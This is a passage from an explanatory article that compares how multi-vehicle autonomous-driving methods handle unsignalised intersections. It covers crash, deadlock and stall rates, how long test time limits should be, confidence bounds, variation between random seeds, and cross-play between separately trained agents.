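| LMDrive | 15 → 3 | 10 → 3 | 24 → 8 |
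| CoDriving | 40 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 1 |
| CoLMDriver | 18 → 6 | 7 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Autoware | 2 → 0 | 21 → 3 | 5 → 2 |
| Total | 371 → 30 | 56 → 18 | 53 → 12 |

Failures to obey stop signs and red lights also fell, from 12 to none.

Without CoSafe, Autoware had the fewest crashes but the most deadlocks, so its main problem is coordination. LMDrive, which uses a language model to drive, had more than twice as many stalls as deadlocks. Its developers would do well to find out why single cars stop for no reason.

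VAD's deadlocks rose from one to five as its crashes fell from 133 to six. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the remaining deadlocks and stalls arise when cars are already too close together for any forward path to work. CoSafe can't make them reverse, so it stops them all. Such a deadlock has often replaced a crash, so it is a much better result than it appears from the deadlock count alone.

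The researchers also tested ARGUS, an earlier safety system that takes control of each car separately, on TCP, UniAD and VAD. It cut their combined crashes from 296 to 61, but deadlocks rose from 14 to 40 because the cars yielded independently of one another. With CoSafe, the same three systems had 20 crashes and 8 deadlocks.

When the researchers switched off CoSafe's deadlock and stall checks on TCP, deadlocks rose from 1 to 9, while crashes stayed at 2. In another version, they left the checks on but made conflicting cars brake at random for up to eight time steps, to set the order at random. That version had 26 crashes and 8 deadlocks. The full system chooses the paths jointly and stores which car should yield to which, so the order doesn't keep changing. This helps prevent livelock, but the evaluation has no category for livelock or starvation, so it doesn't measure how often either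 occurred.

None of these methods shows whether a driver is too timid in traffic that leaves gaps. A researcher could check this by recording the gaps that a waiting car didn't take. If A needs five seconds to cross and lets three eight-second gaps go by, it is being overcautious. If the longest gap was four seconds, it was right to wait, however long that took.

### How long the time limit should be

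Time limits vary widely. The junction scene in highway-env lasts 13 seconds, *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* allows 50 one-second steps, and ULTRA allows two minutes.

A sensible time limit is the time the trip takes on an empty road plus an allowance for waiting. Chandra and colleagues measure delay similarly, as the time a robot takes among others minus the time it takes alone. In highway-env, the allowance for waiting is only about four seconds. The empty-road time should come from one reference driver, because if each method supplied its own, a slow method would get a longer limit.

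The waiting allowance has to depend on the traffic. Suppose a turning driver needs a gap of g seconds, oncoming cars arrive at random at an average of λ per second, and none of them slows down for her. Her average wait is

(e^(λg) − 1 − λg) / λ.

The chance that no car comes for g seconds is e^(−λg). The chance that the driver waits at most w seconds is e^(−λg) × (1 + λw), if w is at most g. With a car every 2.5 seconds on average, λ is 0.4. If the driver needs a five-second gap, the average wait is (e² − 3)/0.4, or 11.0 seconds. The table uses ULTRA's three traffic levels for a single oncoming lane.

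| Average time between cars | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 4 seconds | Wait exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 34% | 13 seconds |
| 2.5 seconds | 11.0 seconds | 65% | 35 seconds |
| 1.7 seconds | 26.8 seconds | 83% | 83 seconds |

This driver takes the first safe gap every time. With a four-second allowance, she would still count as stuck in a third of runs in light traffic and five-sixths of runs in heavy traffic. A five-second standstill threshold would flag her in 59% of runs in medium traffic. Real waits would often be shorter, because some drivers slow down to let others turn. Even so, a limit that suits light traffic can be far too short for heavy traffic.

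The 50-second limit would allow for most waits at the middle level if the trip itself takes less than about 15 seconds. ULTRA's two minutes would cover most waits even in the heaviest of these streams. Longer runs take more computing time and give the cars more opportunities to crash, as in the repeated go-or-yield game.

Researchers can set a generous time limit and record when each run finishes, so that their results don't rely on a single limit. Of 100 crash-free runs, for example, 80 might finish within 13 seconds, 92 within 30 and 95 within 50, with no more finishing by two minutes. The stuck rate would be 20% with a 13-second limit, 8% with a 30-second limit and 5% with a 50-second limit. The 15 runs that finished between 13 and 50 seconds were slow, and researchers would then examine the five unfinished runs for deadlock, livelock, starvation or a stall.

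## What current driving methods score

Cars can settle the order in which they cross through behaviour learned in training, a planner that tests how the other driver reacts, a central coordinator or messages between the cars. Researchers have published tests of all four methods since 2025. The tests use different junctions, traffic and time limits, so success rates of 89% in one and 92% in another don't show which method drives better. For a fair comparison, the same researchers must run the methods in the same scene. Even then, a higher success rate can come from fewer crashes, fewer standstills or both.

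### Habits learned in training

*COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained cars to cross MetaDrive's multi-agent junction without exchanging messages, starting with 30 cars. All the cars run the same neural network, which sets steering and acceleration from 72 laser measurements of the surroundings within 50 metres and 19 numbers describing the car's own motion and route. No programmed rule determines which car goes first. Each car slows down or carries on as it learned to in training, and this works if the other cars' behaviour is compatible with its own.

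Cars that earn points only for their own trips tend to drive selfishly. Cars that earn points only for the group's average can become lazy, because they share in the average even if the others do all the work. COIN combines the two rewards. In training, a network called a critic estimates Q_own, the future reward a car can expect for its own trip. A second critic estimates Q_all, the future average reward of all the cars, from everyone's positions, speeds and actions. The policy learns to choose actions that maximise

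Q_own + (Q_all − V),

where V is an estimate of the group's reward that ignores this car's action. Zhang and colleagues subtract V to isolate the car's own contribution. But V is the same whatever the car does, so subtracting it can't change which action scores best, and any benefit probably comes from elsewhere in the method. The critics work only during training. In the test, each car relies on its own sensors.

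The main comparison is with CoPO, a 2021 method in which each car weighs its own reward against its neighbours'. Training adjusts that weight to improve the whole group's result. Zhang and colleagues ran CoPO's published code themselves. They also tested ITD3, in which each car learns only from its own reward. They trained each method eight times and tested it over 160 episodes in all. The rates are per vehicle.

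| Method | Success | Crash | Off the road | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN | 88.78% | 3.94% | 4.13% | 96.85% |
| CoPO | 75.20% | 16.35% | 5.86% | 97.41% |
| ITD3 | 72.66% | 21.82% | 5.61% | 100.09% |

COIN's success rate was 13.6 points higher than CoPO's. Its crash rate was 12.4 points lower and its off-road rate 1.7 points lower, which accounts for the whole gain. The share of cars that neither succeeded, crashed nor went off the road was slightly higher with COIN (3.2% against 2.6%).

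That share is an unreliable stuck rate because ITD3's rates add up to more than 100%. The study probably counted some cars twice, for example when they hit another car and then left the road. In another of its scenes, where the road narrows to one lane, the rates add up to more than 100% for all seven methods.

The total may also leave out many cars that were still driving when the episode ended. The study's other figures imply that about 75 COIN cars arrived in an average episode and 7 crashed or left the road. If the total also included 30 cars still on the road at the end, the three rates would add up to only about 73%. A jam late in an episode might therefore have little effect on the rates in the table.

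By the same calculation, ITD3 got about 97 cars through per episode, compared with 75 for COIN and 69 for CoPO. But 37 of its cars crashed or left the road, compared with 7 for COIN and 20 for CoPO. MetaDrive replaces crashed cars with new ones, so an aggressive policy can keep traffic flowing when wrecks would block a real road. COIN did better than CoPO on both measures, but its low crash rate came with lower throughput than ITD3's.

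At a roundabout with 40 cars, COIN succeeded in 90.7% of trips and CoPO in 69.0%. Here, most of the gain came from having fewer cars with no recorded outcome, which made up 14% of cars under CoPO and less than 1% under COIN. Many of these cars were probably stuck or very slow. COIN's crash rate was only 8.6 points lower, and slightly more of its cars left the road.

Experiments that removed parts of COIN show that a group reward isn't enough by itself. The full critic has one module that learns how each car affects another's next observation and reward, and a second that learns which cars matter most to the group. With both modules removed, 67.6% of cars at the junction succeeded and 22.7% crashed, which is worse than ITD3, a method that takes no account of the group. Full COIN also coped with different amounts of traffic. After training with 30 cars, its success rate stayed above 90% with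 fewer than 24 cars and fell to 84% with 36.

### Testing how the other driver reacts

Shared habits are less useful when the other drivers learned to drive differently. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* controls one car and tries to find out during the encounter whether the others will yield. It repeats five steps:

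1. It makes many random variations of its current plan for steering and speed.
2. For each variation, a neural network that predicts traffic generates several ways the other drivers might respond, each with a probability. (To save time, similar plans share a set of predictions.)
3. It gives each variation a cost for leaving the intended path, driving at the wrong speed and risking a collision.
4. It averages the variations, giving cheaper ones more weight.
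5. It carries out the first action of the averaged plan.

The weight of a plan with cost S is proportional to e^(−(S − S_min)/β), where S_min is the lowest cost of any plan. A smaller β puts more of the weight on the lowest-cost plan. With β = 1, three plans that cost 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

The second step makes probing possible. Suppose the network predicts that the oncoming driver is equally likely to yield or keep going if the turning car waits. If the car edges forward, the prediction may shift to a 90% chance of yielding, because most drivers would by then have started to brake. This lowers the collision risk of turning, so the planner favours edging forward without needing a separate reward for gathering information. If the oncoming driver keeps going anyway, the predicted risk rises and the planner backs off.

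On the unprotected left turn, the planner had one deadlock and no collisions in 20 runs. A version that ignored its own effect on the other drivers had three deadlocks and one collision. Fewer deadlocks account for two-thirds of the improvement, but that is a difference of only two runs.

The benefit was different when the car merged from a ramp. Expecting other drivers to react makes a planner bolder, but it also needs to detect when they don't. The full planner again had no collisions in 20 runs, while the version that ignored its own effect on other drivers had two. Three other versions predicted drivers' reactions but overestimated their willingness to yield, and had three to five collisions. Two of these merged slightly faster than the full planner, averaging 7.5 and 7.8 seconds against 8.3.

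The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative, so the planner had to handle more than one type. But the car averaged 2.6 metres a second on the left turn, about 9 kilometres an hour. At that speed, both drivers have time to show what they intend and to change their minds. In faster traffic, a driver who edges forward has less time to see how the other responds.

### One coordinator for all the cars

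*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* presents MAPS, in which a central network called the Master works out the order in which cars cross. The Master receives the cars' positions and velocities and sends every car the same four numbers, each between −1 and 1. Each car combines these with its own position and velocity and raises or lowers its target speed by 5 metres a second. The cars receive no other information about one another.

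In principle, the same four-number signal could lead a car from the south to brake and a car from the west to speed up, because each car's response depends on its position. The signal doesn't name a car that should go first. Its numbers have no preset meaning, and the Master and the cars learn to use them by trial and error, usually with one side held fixed while the other learns.

The Master's reward at each step is the reward of the worst-off car, to discourage the Master from sacrificing one car for the others. When the researchers used the cars' average reward instead, the success rate in testing was 80%.

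The 72 test scenes come from 18 designed by hand, each rotated to face all four directions. In each scene, five cars start up to 75 metres from the junction. MAPS controls three of them, and the other two hold their speed whatever happens. The researchers first ran hand-written policies to check that each scene could be solved without a collision.

MAPS got every car through the intersection in all 100 test episodes, without a crash or standstill. The two comparison methods, VN-MADDPG and QMIXwD, failed in 35 and 31 episodes respectively. Cars took an average of 7.8 seconds to cross with MAPS and about 13 seconds with the other two.

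Those failures may include timeouts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer crashes. The training records are a partial guide because they count only collisions. MAPS had 21 collisions in 900 training episodes (2%), compared with 132 (15%) for VN-MADDPG and 147 (16%) for QMIXwD, so it did reduce crashes. But the other two methods failed about twice as often in the test as they had crashed in training, although policies normally do better once they have finished learning. Timeouts may account for part of the difference.

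MAPS also got its perfect score in test episodes drawn from the same 72 scenes used for training. Each scene would have come up about 12 times in the 900 training episodes, so the result shows that MAPS learned to solve those scenes, but not that it could solve new ones.

Other versions of MAPS did less well. The researchers tried signals of different lengths and got success rates of 70% with two numbers, 80% with four, 78% with eight and 72% with sixteen. They attribute the gap between 80% and the final version's 100% to the training procedure. The earlier versions were trained in a single phase, while the final one learned with one car first and then with three.

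Another experiment raises doubts about how much the cars depend on the Master. The researchers kept the trained cars but replaced the Master's signal with either random numbers or four zeros. The average total reward per episode was 56.6 points with the real signal, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with zeros. They conclude that the signal is essential, but the random signals probably caused a crash in no more than about one episode in eight. Each car loses 300 points in a crash and gains at most 50 for crossing, so an episode with a crash scores at least 250 points below the normal average, and random signals lowered the average by only 31 points.

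The cars may therefore have learned much of what to do from their own positions, which would be easier with only 72 scenes. The zeros harmed performance far more, perhaps because the cars had rarely or never received such a signal in training. A test in new scenes, with both real and random signals, would show more clearly what the Master contributes.

The researchers also ran the system with five controlled cars after training it with three, and it succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes. This suggests the cars can follow the signal in a larger group. But the two tests differ in more than the number of controlled cars, since controlling all five would leave no car driving at a fixed speed regardless of the others.

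### The same decision without a coordinator

A coordinator is a single point of failure, because the cars would have no information about each other if the Master stopped sending. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each car make its own decisions, using information that the other cars send by radio.

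Each car has an "opinion" z between 0 (yield) and 1 (go), which starts out neutral at 0.5. It changes according to

0.1 × dz/dt = −z + ½[1 + tanh(u × I)].

Here u grows as the car gets closer to the junction or its opinion moves away from neutral. The term I is the sum of the influences on the car. It falls when a car with a conflicting path has committed to going and rises when one has committed to yielding. Cars whose paths don't conflict have a weaker influence. If I is strongly positive, z moves towards 1, and if it is strongly negative, z moves towards 0.

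Despite the name of the method, the opinion doesn't make the final decision. It only affects how fast the car approaches. Once the car is 5 metres from the centre, the program calculates when it could cross at the earliest and compares that period with those of conflicting cars that have already committed to going. If the periods overlap by less than 0.6 seconds, the car commits to going. Otherwise it yields until the other car has left. (Cars that would merge into the same lane use a different time check.)

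For example, a left-turning car with a top speed of 8 metres a second would occupy the junction from 0.6 to 2.4 seconds after reaching the 5-metre line. A conflicting left-turning car that arrives one second later would occupy it from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds. The two periods overlap by 0.8 seconds, so the later car yields. If it arrives 1.3 seconds later, the overlap is about 0.5 seconds and it can go. A car yields only to one that has already committed to going and won't change its decision. As long as the messages arrive, this should prevent cars from waiting for each other in a circle.

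Varma and colleagues simulated four cars in all 81 combinations of turning left, turning right and going straight. They report that no cars collided but give no success, stuck or crash rates. Instead, they compare the time the last car takes to leave the intersection with the time it would take under a first-come, first-served rule, and publish three cases.

| Case | First come, first served | Opinion method |
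|---|---|---|
| All four turn left | 22.20 seconds | 22.25 seconds |
| Two turn left, two turn right | 17.09 seconds | 17.20 seconds |
| The same, with one car starting a metre closer | 17.09 seconds | 12.50 seconds |

The paper describes its method as faster in every case with a real conflict, but the method was slightly slower in two of these three cases. In the third, one car fitted into a gap and crossed before its turn, which saved 4.6 seconds. The method mostly follows the order of arrival and sometimes improves on it, and a one-metre difference in starting distance can determine whether it does.

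Every car in these simulations broadcasts its route and follows it exactly. The experiment shows that cars can set the crossing order without a coordinator under those conditions, but it doesn't include human drivers or cars without radios.

### Messages in plain English

Human drivers could take part more easily if cars sent messages in ordinary language. *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test environment for this, TalkingVehiclesGym. It uses the CARLA simulator, but a program describes the scene to each car in words, so the cars don't have to interpret camera images. Every half-second of simulated time, a large language model chooses a driving command such as "slow down" and writes a message to the other cars.

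In Cui and colleagues' learning method, LLM+Debrief, the cars' language models discuss what went wrong after a failed run and agree on a strategy. Each model then writes a summary that becomes part of its instructions for the next run. The language model itself isn't retrained. Cui and colleagues allowed up to 60 practice runs per scene. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) republishes the method under that new name, with the same main results.

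One of the six scenes is a left turn at a signalised intersection, where the turning car's light requires it to yield. The cars don't negotiate. A row of trucks blocks the turning car's view of the oncoming lane, but the first truck can send a message to report an approaching car. The table shows the results over 90 test runs per method.

| Method | Messages | Success | Crash | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
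| Language model without practice | No | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Language model without practice | Yes | 14.4% | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Each car reviews its own runs | Yes | 47.8% | 51.1% | 1.1% |
| Each car stores corrected examples | Yes | 38.9% | 43.3% | 17.8% |
| Cars discuss failures together | Yes | 92.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

Messages alone helped little. The cars that discussed failures together did better than the cars that reviewed their own runs, entirely because they crashed less. They also did better than the cars that stored corrected examples, and about a third of that gain came from fewer timeouts.

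In the three scenes where cars did have to negotiate, those that had discussed their failures succeeded in 95.6% of trips when overtaking a stopped truck, 93.3% when joining a highway and 81.1% when leaving one. In the highway scenes, cars that learned separately did better without messages. For instance, when each car reviewed its own runs, the success rate for leaving the highway was 67.2% without messages and 45.6% with them. Cui and colleagues suspect that poorly learned messages acted as noise.

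Cars that hadn't practised had two common problems. Some messages left out what the other driver needed, and others were clear to a human reader but the receiving car didn't act on them. Cars that practised together ended up using short signals such as "hold" and "go" because they sometimes misunderstood longer sentences. In harder scenes, such as leaving the highway, the discussion sometimes didn't reveal any fault in a strategy that wasn't working.

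In the negotiation scenes, a mediator let only one car send a message at a time, and the same car always began, so the cars didn't have to settle who would speak first. The researchers also assumed that every car sent truthful messages and did what it announced.

The language model was far too slow for a real road. In the left-turn scene, it took about 11 seconds to reason and another 1.3 to produce a decision, with the simulation paused. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time.

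Cui and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller, faster language model to copy the successful runs. In the left-turn scene, it took 0.44 seconds per decision, just under the half-second between decisions, and succeeded in 96.7% of runs with no crashes. In the scene where a car overtakes a stopped truck with the truck's help, it also had no crashes, but it was too cautious and 16.7% of runs timed out. With its best strategy for that scene, the large model had no timeouts but crashed in 1.1% of runs.

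### Negotiation while the car keeps driving

*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the delay by separating negotiation from driving. A fast network steers the car continuously from sensor data, while a slower language model negotiates with other cars within 70 metres. The fast network follows the most recent agreement between the cars.

Cars broadcast their planned paths, and the program groups cars whose paths may conflict. The cars in a group take turns sending messages for up to three rounds. After each round, a language model judges whether the cars agree, and the program scores their new paths for safety and efficiency. If a score is too low, the cars are told so before the next round.

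The researchers tested CoLMDriver on InterDrive, their own benchmark of 92 tasks in CARLA with two to eight controlled cars. Four of its ten scene types are intersections, and the others involve merging or changing lanes. A task counts as a success only if the cars complete their routes without losing any points for collisions. The study also reports the share of the route that the cars completed and an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision, but it doesn't report a crash rate.

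The table shows the results for intersections without additional traffic. The rule-based method assigns the crossing order by traffic rules. CoDriving is another cooperative system, while the cars in the last two methods drive independently.

| Method | Success | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLMDriver | 72% | 88.8% | 0.86 |
| Rule-based order | 72% | 95.9% | 0.81 |
| CoDriving | 61% | 90.6% | 0.71 |
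| TCP | 50% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| LMDrive | 17% | 57.9% | 0.79 |

At intersections, CoLMDriver, whose cars negotiate in English, was no more successful than a method that applies traffic rules. It lost fewer points for collisions but completed less of its routes, so it probably had fewer or less heavily penalised crashes and more cars that didn't get through. TCP had the best infraction score but succeeded in only half the tasks, which suggests that many of its failures were standstills. With LMDrive, the researchers saw pairs of cars stop close together, each yielding to the other.

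Across all scene types, the study reports a success rate of 80% for CoLMDriver and 72% for the rule-based order. CoLMDriver's lead comes from merging and lane changing, and it may be smaller than reported. The other systems' overall scores match the average of their results over 18 intersection, 20 merging and 8 lane-changing routes, but the same calculation gives 77% for CoLMDriver.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of CoLMDriver and measured the effect across all the scene types.

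| Version | Success | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 13% | 96.4% | 0.49 |
| Negotiation without groups | 0% | 10.4% | 0.94 |
| Negotiation in groups | 65% | 95.2% | 0.78 |
| Groups, with safety and efficiency feedback | 74% | 91.9% | 0.86 |
| Full system, which also checks for agreement | 80% | 94.1% | 0.90 |

Without negotiation, the cars covered nearly all of their routes but collided often. When they negotiated without first forming groups, they kept stopping and completed no tasks, yet that version had the best infraction score in the table. The full system completed slightly less of its routes than the version without negotiation, so its gain came from fewer or less heavily penalised collisions.

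The main results assume that the language model answers instantly. When the researchers included its real computing time in the merging scenes, CoLMDriver's driving score, which multiplies route completion by the infraction score, fell by 6.6% but stayed above 90 out of 100. This loss is small for a system that negotiates in sentences, and it supports letting the car keep driving while it negotiates. The loss could be larger at intersections, where cars may have less time to agree than when merging.

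## How far a score can be trusted: sample size, new scenes and unfamiliar partners

A car with a true crash rate of 2% has a 13% chance of getting through 100 episodes without a crash (0.98^100). A clean record can therefore be luck. To find the highest crash rate p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean episodes, researchers set the chance of such a record at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

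*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* reports no crashes in 100 test episodes, but the true crash rate could still be about 3%. The exact 95% upper limit is 2.95%, and the quick approximation 3/n, where n is the number of episodes, gives almost the same answer. The planner that had no collisions in 20 left turns could have a true rate of up to 14%. It takes 299 crash-free episodes to bring the limit below 1% and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

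Medical researchers use the same limit when nobody in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In driving tests, this means asking what the simulator registers as a crash. The 95% level is only a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* notes that an exact formula allows stricter levels. At 99%, the limit after 100 crash-free episodes is 4.5%.

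When some episodes fail, the uncertainty runs in both directions. The same driving system succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes with five controlled cars. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true rate:

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where s is the measured share (0.94), n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 87.5% to 97.2%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A rival method with 90 successes in 100 might really be the better one.

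These formulas assume that the episodes are a random sample of the scenes that matter. The 100 clean episodes all came from the 72 training scenes, so the 3% limit applies only to those. Even among the 72, two could always end in a crash, since 100 random draws would miss both about 6% of the time. The researchers had removed the randomness from the cars' decisions, so running each scene once would probably have shown whether any of them ends in a crash, without any statistics.

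### Many episodes, one trained network

More episodes narrow the range for one trained network's score, but they don't show how the score would change if the researchers trained the network again. Training depends on chance, including in the network's starting values and the actions it tries. A number called the random seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed can produce a different driver. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

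An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how much the random seed can affect results. The researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. A standard statistical test found a clear difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although they differed only by chance.

Driving policies trained by the same method can have different success rates when only the random seed changes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy from Singapore to Boston five times with different seeds. At one stage of training, the five policies had an average success rate of 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. Chance variation in the 800 test scenes would explain a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.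 When they adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore, the standard deviation at one stage was just 0.4 points. A researcher can't know in advance how much her results will vary between seeds.

If she trains k networks and tests each in m episodes, the standard error of the average success rate p is roughly

√[σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(k × m)],

where σ is the standard deviation between networks. Only the second term shrinks as she adds episodes. With σ at 8.9 points and p at 78.3%, one network tested in 100,000 episodes gives a standard error of 8.9 points. Five networks tested in 100 episodes each give 4.4 points, half the error from one two-hundredth of the episodes.

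Researchers have not agreed on how many training runs are needed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate the number from the difference a researcher wants to detect and the acceptable risk of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) acknowledges that many groups can do only a few runs and recommends that they publish intervals instead of bare averages. *Position* (2024) found that intervals for comparing algorithms across several tasks became reliable only with more than 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Most driving research cannot do that many runs. Sisask and colleagues needed eight to ten days on a high-end graphics processor to train each of their models, so 100 runs would take over two years on that machine.

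The study with 100 clean episodes used one fixed seed for every method, while the COIN study trained each method eight times. Testing one trained network is enough for a company that wants to know how that network drives before installing it, but showing that one training method beats another requires training several networks with each method.

### A planner guided by a learned speed

In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of making the left turn in highway-env, testing many more episodes than most studies.

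The first is a hand-designed planner that uses model predictive control. Ten times a second, it computes the steering and acceleration for the next 16 steps that best follow a planned path at a target speed, then carries out only the first step. If it predicts a collision with another car within a set time, it lowers the target speed steadily to zero.

The second is a hybrid, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets the target speed and the planner does the rest. The planner's emergency slowdown stays on during training, so the network learns to work with it. In the third, a network learns to control the car without a planner.

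The car had 13 seconds to finish the turn. Each episode started with 2, 5 or 10 vehicles, and more kept arriving. Each method ran for 1,000 episodes at each traffic level.

| Traffic | Method | Success | Crash | Off the road or timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Hybrid | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Light | Planner alone | 89.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Light | Learning alone | 83.4% | 5.9% | 10.7% |
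| Moderate | Hybrid | 82.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | Planner alone | 77.6% | 22.3% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | Learning alone | 73.8% | 26.1% | 0.1% |
| Heavy | Hybrid | 67.3% | 32.2% | 0.5% |
| Heavy | Planner alone | 62.8% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Heavy | Learning alone | 53.3% | 42.1% | 4.6% |
| All levels | Hybrid | 81.6% | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| All levels | Planner alone | 76.6% | 23.1% | 0.3% |
| All levels | Learning alone | 70.2% | 24.7% | 5.1% |

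The other cars did not try to avoid collisions and some crashes were unavoidable, so the differences between methods are more informative than the rates themselves.

Rahmani and colleagues report that the hybrid had a 21% lower collision rate and a 6.5% higher success rate than the planner. Both figures are relative. The crash rate was 23.1% for the planner and 18.2% for the hybrid, a drop of 4.9 percentage points, or 21% of the planner's rate. The success rate rose by 5.0 points from 76.6%, a relative increase of 6.5%. Over 3,000 runs, the hybrid had 146 fewer crashes and 149 more successes, so the two percentages describe almost the same episodes despite their different sizes.

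The researchers used Fisher's exact test to check whether this gap could be luck. The hybrid and the planner had 1,238 crashes between them in 6,000 episodes. If those crashes were divided at random between the two methods, a gap at least this large would appear less than once in a thousand times. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2.8 to 6.9 percentage points, so the hybrid's advantage in these scenes is real, but its size is less certain.

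The researchers' conclusion that the benefit weakens in dense traffic holds in relative terms, since the crash rate fell by 50% in light traffic, 23% in moderate and 12% in heavy. In percentage points, however, the reductions were 5.3, 5.1 and 4.2, which are too close to tell apart with 1,000 episodes each. In heavy traffic, the p-value was 0.039 for the difference in success and 0.053 for the difference in crashes. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence for the two is nearly the same.

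The ranking of the other two methods depends on which outcome is measured. In light traffic, learning alone crashed less often than the planner (5.9% against 10.5%) but also succeeded less often (83.4% against 89.4%), because it left the road or ran out of time in 10.7% of episodes. Rahmani and colleagues report those two failures as one figure and write that most were off-road exits, but they don't give the split, so readers can't calculate a stuck rate for this method. The 10.7% is also odd, because the same figure in moderate traffic was 0.1%. The hybrid trained only in heavy traffic, and if the learning-only network did too, a nearly empty junction may have been unlike the scenes it trained on.

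When all traffic levels are pooled, the crash rates for the planner (23.1%) and learning alone (24.7%) are not significantly different, but only because learning alone crashed less often in light traffic and more often in moderate and heavy traffic. The pooled rates also give each level equal weight. On a road where traffic is light 80% of the time, moderate 15% and heavy 5%, the crash rates would be 13.6% for the planner and 10.7% for learning alone.

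In the table, the planner alone crashed in 692 of its 3,000 episodes and timed out in at most 10, so its problem in this test was bad timing and rarely excess caution. This also contradicts part of the researchers' explanation, which is that the planner alone tends either to misjudge other cars or to react too conservatively and time out.

Rahmani and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so Fisher's test supports a claim only about the particular network they trained. The planner involves no training, so its 23.1% would stay about the same if they repeated the experiment, but the hybrid's 18.2% might change. A five-point shift between seeds, well within the range in the Boston experiment, could remove the hybrid's advantage or double it.

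### The same drivers on a new road

Rahmani and colleagues also tested the three drivers, without retraining, on merging into traffic from a motorway slip road. They again ran 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels, with one, two or four other vehicles.

Learning alone left the road in all 3,000 episodes, within the first few steps. It had no collisions, so the formula at the start of this section gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its crash rate. That would look like an excellent result in a table without an off-road column. The researchers attribute the failure to learned steering and acceleration patterns that didn't suit the new layout. The network's input also included each car's position in fixed map coordinates, so it may have learned where to steer at particular points on one map.

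The planner and the hybrid both succeeded in every episode with one or two other vehicles. With four, the planner succeeded in 87.8% of episodes and the hybrid in 83.3%, and the rest ended in crashes. The hybrid was 4.5 points behind, the same margin by which it led at the junction in heavy traffic. The researchers suggest that its network had learned speed changes that suit crossing traffic but disturb a merge. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. A hand-designed planner carries over less learned behaviour of this kind, which helps on a new road even if it means somewhat worse performance on the familiar one.

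A new city changes more than the layout. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues took a network that had learned to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It succeeded in 42% of cases. They then let it practise by self-play on Singapore's map, with a simple reward and no recordings of local drivers, and its success rate rose above 90%. Self-play in Boston helped much less, so practice on the right map was an important part of the gain. (Their definition of success is reaching the goal in time, with no separate condition about collisions.)

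### Habits that strangers lack

Cars that train only with copies of themselves can learn habits that fail with other partners, and testing them on a new map doesn't reveal this. Suppose two groups of cars train separately for the left turn. Group A learns to let the car going straight cross first, while group B learns to let the turning car go first. Either habit works if both cars have it.

| | Oncoming car from A | Oncoming car from B |
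|---|---|---|
| Turning car from A | Success | Both wait: stuck |
| Turning car from B | Both go: crash | Success |

Each group scores 100% when tested on its own. When cars from different groups meet, they always crash or get stuck, depending on which car comes from which group. Testing each group separately would not reveal this problem, however many episodes were run.

Cross-play testing measures how well agents perform with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train several sets of agents separately, pair them in every combination and enter the scores in a grid. The diagonal shows how agents score with the partners they trained with, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used such a grid for a cooperative game and found that some separately trained agents had very different strategies and often misunderstood each other.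 It recommends cross-play as an easy way to gauge whether agents could coordinate with people. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play between agents trained by the same method with different seeds from cross-play between agents trained by different methods. Pairing different methods is closer to a road where several companies' cars meet. At a left turn, each network can drive either the turning car or the oncoming one, so a grid for five networks has 25 cells, five of which are self-play.

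The few cross-play tests in driving have found little sign of conventions that work only among cars trained together. In 2022, *Nocturne* mixed cars from different training runs and found no drop in performance. But the cars were still far from coordinating as well as people do, and the paper limited its conclusion to that level of skill. Cars that often fail with partners from their own training run may not have developed conventions that unfamiliar partners could break.

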